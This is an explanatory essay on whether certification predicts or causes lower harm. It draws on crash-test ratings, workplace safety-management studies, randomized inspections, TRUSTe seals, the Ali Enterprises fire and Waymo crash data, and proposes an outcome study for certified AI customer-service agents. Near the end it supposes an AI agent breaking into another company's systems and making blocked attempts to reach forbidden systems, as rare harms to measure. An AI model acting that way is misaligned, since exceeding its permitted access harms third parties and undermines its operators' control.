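An independent assessor with full access can still certify a product against requirements that do little to prevent harm. Outcome studies can reveal this because they measure deaths, injuries or losses directly.

### Signals and causes

Suppose certified factories have four injuries a year per 100 workers and uncertified ones have six. A buyer who wants a safer factory can rely on that difference whatever its cause. A regulator deciding whether to make certification compulsory also needs to know whether certification caused the difference, because the certified factories may have had the lower injury rate before they were certified.

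Conversely, if a scheme attracts dangerous factories and cuts their injuries from ten to eight, it prevents harm, but a buyer who prefers certified factories will still end up with the more dangerous ones if uncertified factories have fewer than eight injuries.

To estimate the effect of certification, researchers usually match certified firms with uncertified ones of similar size in the same industry, then compare how both groups change. If injuries fall by two per 100 workers at the certified firms and by one at the matched firms, the estimated effect is a fall of one per 100 workers. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The estimate is wrong if something else changed only at the certified firms, such as a new manager who applied for the certificate and also repaired the machines. Choosing by lottery which firms an assessor visits avoids that problem.

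### Crash-test ratings and driver deaths

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, crash-tests cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Its side-impact test simulates an SUV driving into the side of the car. Automotive Fleet (2011) reports that, compared with drivers of cars rated poor, drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash and drivers of cars rated acceptable were 64% less likely. The analysis allowed for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. It included only cars with side airbags, so airbags alone can't explain the difference.

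Another test simulates a frontal crash in which only a quarter of the car's width hits another vehicle or a tree. According to *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of cars rated poor. Drivers of cars rated acceptable were 11% less likely to die, and drivers of cars rated marginal 5%, though the 5% difference was not statistically significant. The benefit is smaller than in the side-impact study, probably in part because the researchers counted all frontal crashes, many of which don't resemble the test.

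*Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) found a clear trend towards fewer driver deaths in vehicles with better crash test ratings, but not in all vehicle groups. Death rates for vehicles rated acceptable or marginal didn't always fall between those for vehicles rated good and poor.

Driver behaviour complicates these comparisons. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* attributes the higher death rates in sports and muscle cars mostly to how people drive them. If cautious drivers tend to choose well-rated cars, some of the benefit of their caution will look like an effect of the ratings in a simple comparison. Adjusting for drivers' age and sex removes only part of this bias.

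IIHS (2026) estimates that vehicle improvements made in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. The researchers compared death rates for cars with different ratings, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of cars rated good had not risen. But some manufacturers would have made stronger cars anyway, so the tests themselves probably saved fewer lives, and it is harder to work out how many.

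Even a tenth of that would be about 4,800 lives. The institute received $600 million from its members over the period, or roughly $125,000 for each of those lives. Neither this figure nor the institute's claim of a nearly 900-fold return includes what manufacturers spent on making cars stronger.

Few cars did well when the institute introduced these tests, but almost every new model earned a good rating by the time the institute updated or dropped them. At that point a rating no longer helps buyers choose between new cars, even if the test caused much of the improvement. The institute made its side-impact test more severe in 2021 and began rating the protection of back-seat passengers in one of its frontal tests in 2022.

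### Safety management and workplace injuries

OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001, was a standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covered an organisation's procedures, so it is a closer comparison for AI management certificates than a crash test is.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for US workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Using matching and difference-in-differences, the researchers estimated that certification then reduced cases by a further 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. On this evidence, certification was a good indicator of a safer workplace and also improved safety.

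A Danish study, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), also found fewer severe accidents at certified workplaces, but did not find that certification caused the difference. It compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety management with 12,297 that didn't. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was 14% lower two years before certification and 15% lower three years after it. The researchers found no fall in the adopters' risk of reportable accidents overall, relative to the other workplaces, by the three-year follow-up.

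Dyreborg and colleagues give two possible explanations for the early difference. Safer workplaces may be the ones that seek certification, or workplaces may become safer while preparing for it. If preparation is the reason, the prospect of certification did prevent accidents, but a comparison that starts on the certification date would miss most of the benefit.

The two studies used different outcomes in different countries, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Both suggest that a buyer can expect a certified workplace to be somewhat safer than average. Neither assigned certification at random, so it remains unclear how much of that difference is due to certification.

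The same may not hold for ISO/IEC 42001. A factory manager usually hears when a machine injures a worker, and the firm may have to pay. The refund agent's supplier may never learn that a customer gave up a valid claim, so it knows less about the harm and has less reason to prevent it.

### Randomly chosen inspections

Some of the best evidence on outside checks comes from government workplace inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected firms in California with 409 similar firms that were not inspected. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% relative to the comparison firms. The margins of error were wide, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 18% for the reduction in injury rates.

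The inspections were random, but the researchers didn't have the list of firms from which the inspected ones were drawn, so they had to find similar firms for comparison. The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review with the same title as the study, therefore classes the study as nonexperimental. It rates the causal evidence as moderate.

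A later study used a real lottery. Between 2001 and 2010, the federal safety regulator chose some of the most dangerous US workplaces for inspection at random. Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, describes the results for 13,251 establishments:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Fall in serious injuries at establishments chosen for inspection | 3% |
| Estimated fall at those actually inspected | 4%, or 0.8 injuries each |
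| Chance of a result at least this large if inspections had no effect | 7% |
| Establishments not chosen but inspected within three years anyway | 24% |

These results come from the analysis the researchers planned in advance. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect of 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. The longer period explains some of the difference in the number of injuries. Inspections in the comparison group probably also made the planned estimate too low. Even so, the planned analysis deserves considerable weight, because the researchers couldn't choose it after seeing the results.

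Inspections were cheap compared with their likely benefits. Each one cost the regulator about $3,400, which works out to roughly $4,250 per serious injury prevented on the lower estimate. Johnson and colleagues calculate that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections were likely to help most.

A certification body usually has less power than a government inspector, so its visits may have less effect. But in Gujarat, where audit reports went to the regulator, pollution fell once auditors had a reason to report honestly.

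### Trust seals on untrustworthy websites

In the 2000s, websites paid for seals from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with seals were more trustworthy. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a new email address, counted the messages that arrived, and tested downloads for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

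| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained after he controlled for the popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

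BBBOnLine, a competitor of TRUSTe, examined applicants more thoroughly. Three of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for other sites, but that difference could be due to chance. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, those with BBBOnLine's seal were estimated to be more likely to be untrustworthy, though this difference was also not statistically significant. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against TRUSTe's seal than in favour of BBBOnLine's.

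Edelman uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to show when a seal should increase a visitor's confidence:

P(good | certified) = P(good) × P(certified | good) / P(certified)

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal failed this test, because 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones.

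TRUSTe relied largely on sites to assess themselves. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It also got worse at choosing members. Edelman found that none of the 28 sites with its seal in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but by January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 members were. These figures assume that sites which later proved untrustworthy had always been so.

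TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one first had to change its policies, practices or website. Both statements could be true even if the seal was not a good signal, because TRUSTe may have slightly improved sites that were worse than average to begin with.

Another defence is that the seal concerned privacy, while SiteAdvisor also looked for spyware and excessive email. The site Maxmoolah had the seal, but someone who gave it an email address received 485 different messages a week. This didn't necessarily break TRUSTe's rules, because they set no limit on the number of emails, but most visitors who saw the seal would not have known that.

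### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 20 August 2012, the Italian company RINA certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under SA8000, a standard for working conditions, according to a statement by the scheme's owner in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Q & A*. On 11 September, a fire at the factory killed about 260 people.

ECCHR's *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan* reports that a local subcontractor carried out the audit. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Justice for the Ali Enterprises victims* says the building had no working fire alarm and only one functional fire exit. Both organisations campaigned against the companies involved, and ECCHR, a legal advocacy group, works with the victims' association. RINA has defended its actions (Just Style, 2018).

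The cause of the fire is still in dispute. Pakistani courts had sentenced two men to death for starting it, but the Supreme Court acquitted them in June 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Top court acquits two MQM workers* (2026). The acquittal doesn't establish that the fire was an accident. But even arson would not excuse an auditor who missed blocked exits, because workers need a way out however a fire starts.

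This one case shows that a certified factory can be deadly. The scheme's owner investigated the audit, ordered unannounced fire inspections of other certified factories in Pakistan and temporarily stopped issuing certificates, and the case gave it good reason to do so.

The case can't show whether certified factories were more dangerous than others. Suppose one of 100 certified factories had a deadly fire over ten years, compared with 30 of 1,000 similar uncertified ones. The certified factories would still have had a third of the risk. ECCHR also cites disasters at other factories to argue that social audits are part of the problem, but these examples leave out the certified factories that had no disasters and the uncertified ones that did.

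### Why crash tests did better than trust seals

Crash testers examine the car itself, in a crash similar to those that kill people. Police record deaths regardless of the car's rating, so researchers can check whether test results predict deaths. The institute also changes a test once nearly every new car does well in it. TRUSTe had hardly any of these advantages. It relied on sites' descriptions of themselves, and an outsider's data was needed to show how they behaved.

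Workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001 were also safer, so a certificate can be useful without a physical test. But the researchers who studied those workplaces had good injury records, which most certification schemes lack. The user studies of WCAG measured people's problems directly but included too few conforming sites. With so few schemes to compare, we can't tell which of these conditions matters most.

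A test conversation with the refund agent is fairly similar to a crash test. An assessor watches the agent do its job, and a customer who isn't told about a legal remedy could easily give up a valid claim. But there is no equivalent of police records, because nobody routinely counts the customers who gave up.

### Waymo's crash record

Such records exist for driverless cars, which are AI systems, because the US road safety regulator requires their operators to report crashes. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, also publishes its mileage.

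In July 2026, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reported 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. Collision Repair Mag notes that the researchers had only about 555,000 Waymo miles in Austin. At the average human crash rate in the study, that distance would produce about two crashes, so the Austin result means very little.

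Waymo has published its own comparison for 271.3 million miles up to June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo had about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. The institute's figure for injury crashes is almost the same as Waymo's, but both rely on the company's crash reports and mileage.

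In these results, Waymo increases the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, for both groups. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make its relative crash rate look almost twice as high as it is.

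The difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. The difference was much smaller for rear-end crashes, of which Waymo's cars had 88 and human drivers would have had about 169.

The results apply only to the kind of driving studied. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the institute's study excluded freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo acknowledges that its cities have little snow and that it can't adjust for the time of day. It compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk ones, because nobody has good mileage data for sober drivers or taxis alone.

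Even with these limits, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets where they operate. This doesn't show that certification reduces harm, because nobody compared certified driverless cars with uncertified ones. Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough using a separate safety case (a documented argument supported by tests), and later uses the crash data to check that process. A certification body could use outcome data in the same way.

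Doing this across the industry would require better data. Only Waymo published enough mileage for the institute's study, and the researchers had to read crash descriptions by hand. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the institute wants a standard national system for reporting driverless cars' crashes and mileage.

### A study of AI certificates

None of the AI studies discussed here links a certificate or safety score to later incidents in use, though other studies may. The incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 can't establish such a link either. A developer that published 19 cases may have caused more harm than one that published none, or it may have looked harder for them or run far more agents.

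A study of customer-service agents could start with a failure that happens fairly often, such as leaving out the legal remedy when a customer reports faulty goods. Breaches of the refund limit would be a poor choice of outcome because payment software can prevent nearly all of them. Every shop in the study would use the same definition of the failure, and each shop's exposure would be its number of conversations about faulty goods, the equivalent of miles driven in a study of car crashes.

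Assessors could read random samples of conversations from all the shops, without knowing which agents have certificates, and record which version of each agent was in use. The researchers shouldn't rely on suppliers' own incident reports, because certified suppliers may monitor their agents more closely and so report more failures, which would make certification look harmful.

The number of incidents needed depends mainly on how much certification reduces them. These figures assume two groups with equal exposure, independent incidents and an 80% chance of a statistically significant result:

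| True reduction in incidents | Incidents needed in the two groups together |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 70 |
| 20% | about 640 |
| 10% | about 2,800 |

If uncertified agents omit the remedy in 2% of conversations and certified ones in 1%, the study needs about 2,300 conversations in each group. But conversations from the same shop tend to be alike. With 50 conversations per shop and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the study needs about 8,000 conversations per group, from 160 shops. Doubling the number of conversations read at each shop would reduce the number of shops only to about 140 per group.

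Shared suppliers could be a bigger obstacle. If the same ten suppliers serve all 320 shops, the study may have little more than ten independent cases, no matter how many conversations the assessors read.

This kind of study is impractical for very rare harms. Suppose an uncertified supplier's agent breaks into another company's systems once in 200 years of operation, and certification halves that rate. Detecting the difference would take roughly 19,000 supplier-years of data. Researchers could instead count near misses, such as blocked attempts to reach a forbidden system, but they would first need evidence that near misses predict serious incidents.

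To measure whether certification signals less harm, researchers would compare certified agents with similar uncertified ones. Test scores would be more informative than a pass or fail result, because researchers could check whether agents with better scores later failed less often, as they did with crash ratings.

The scheme could measure the effect of certification by holding a lottery among applicants. Half would go through certification now and the other half a year later. Since all of them had applied, the difference between the groups would not reflect which suppliers wanted a certificate. The main analysis should keep suppliers in the group they were assigned to, even if some drop out. Otherwise the certified group might contain only those that found the test easy.

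The lottery would still miss improvements that suppliers made before applying, which may have been important in Denmark. Researchers could look for these by sampling conversations starting when the scheme is announced. They should also publish their main outcome and analysis before the draw, since the federal inspection lottery gave an effect of 3%, 4% or 9% depending on the analysis.
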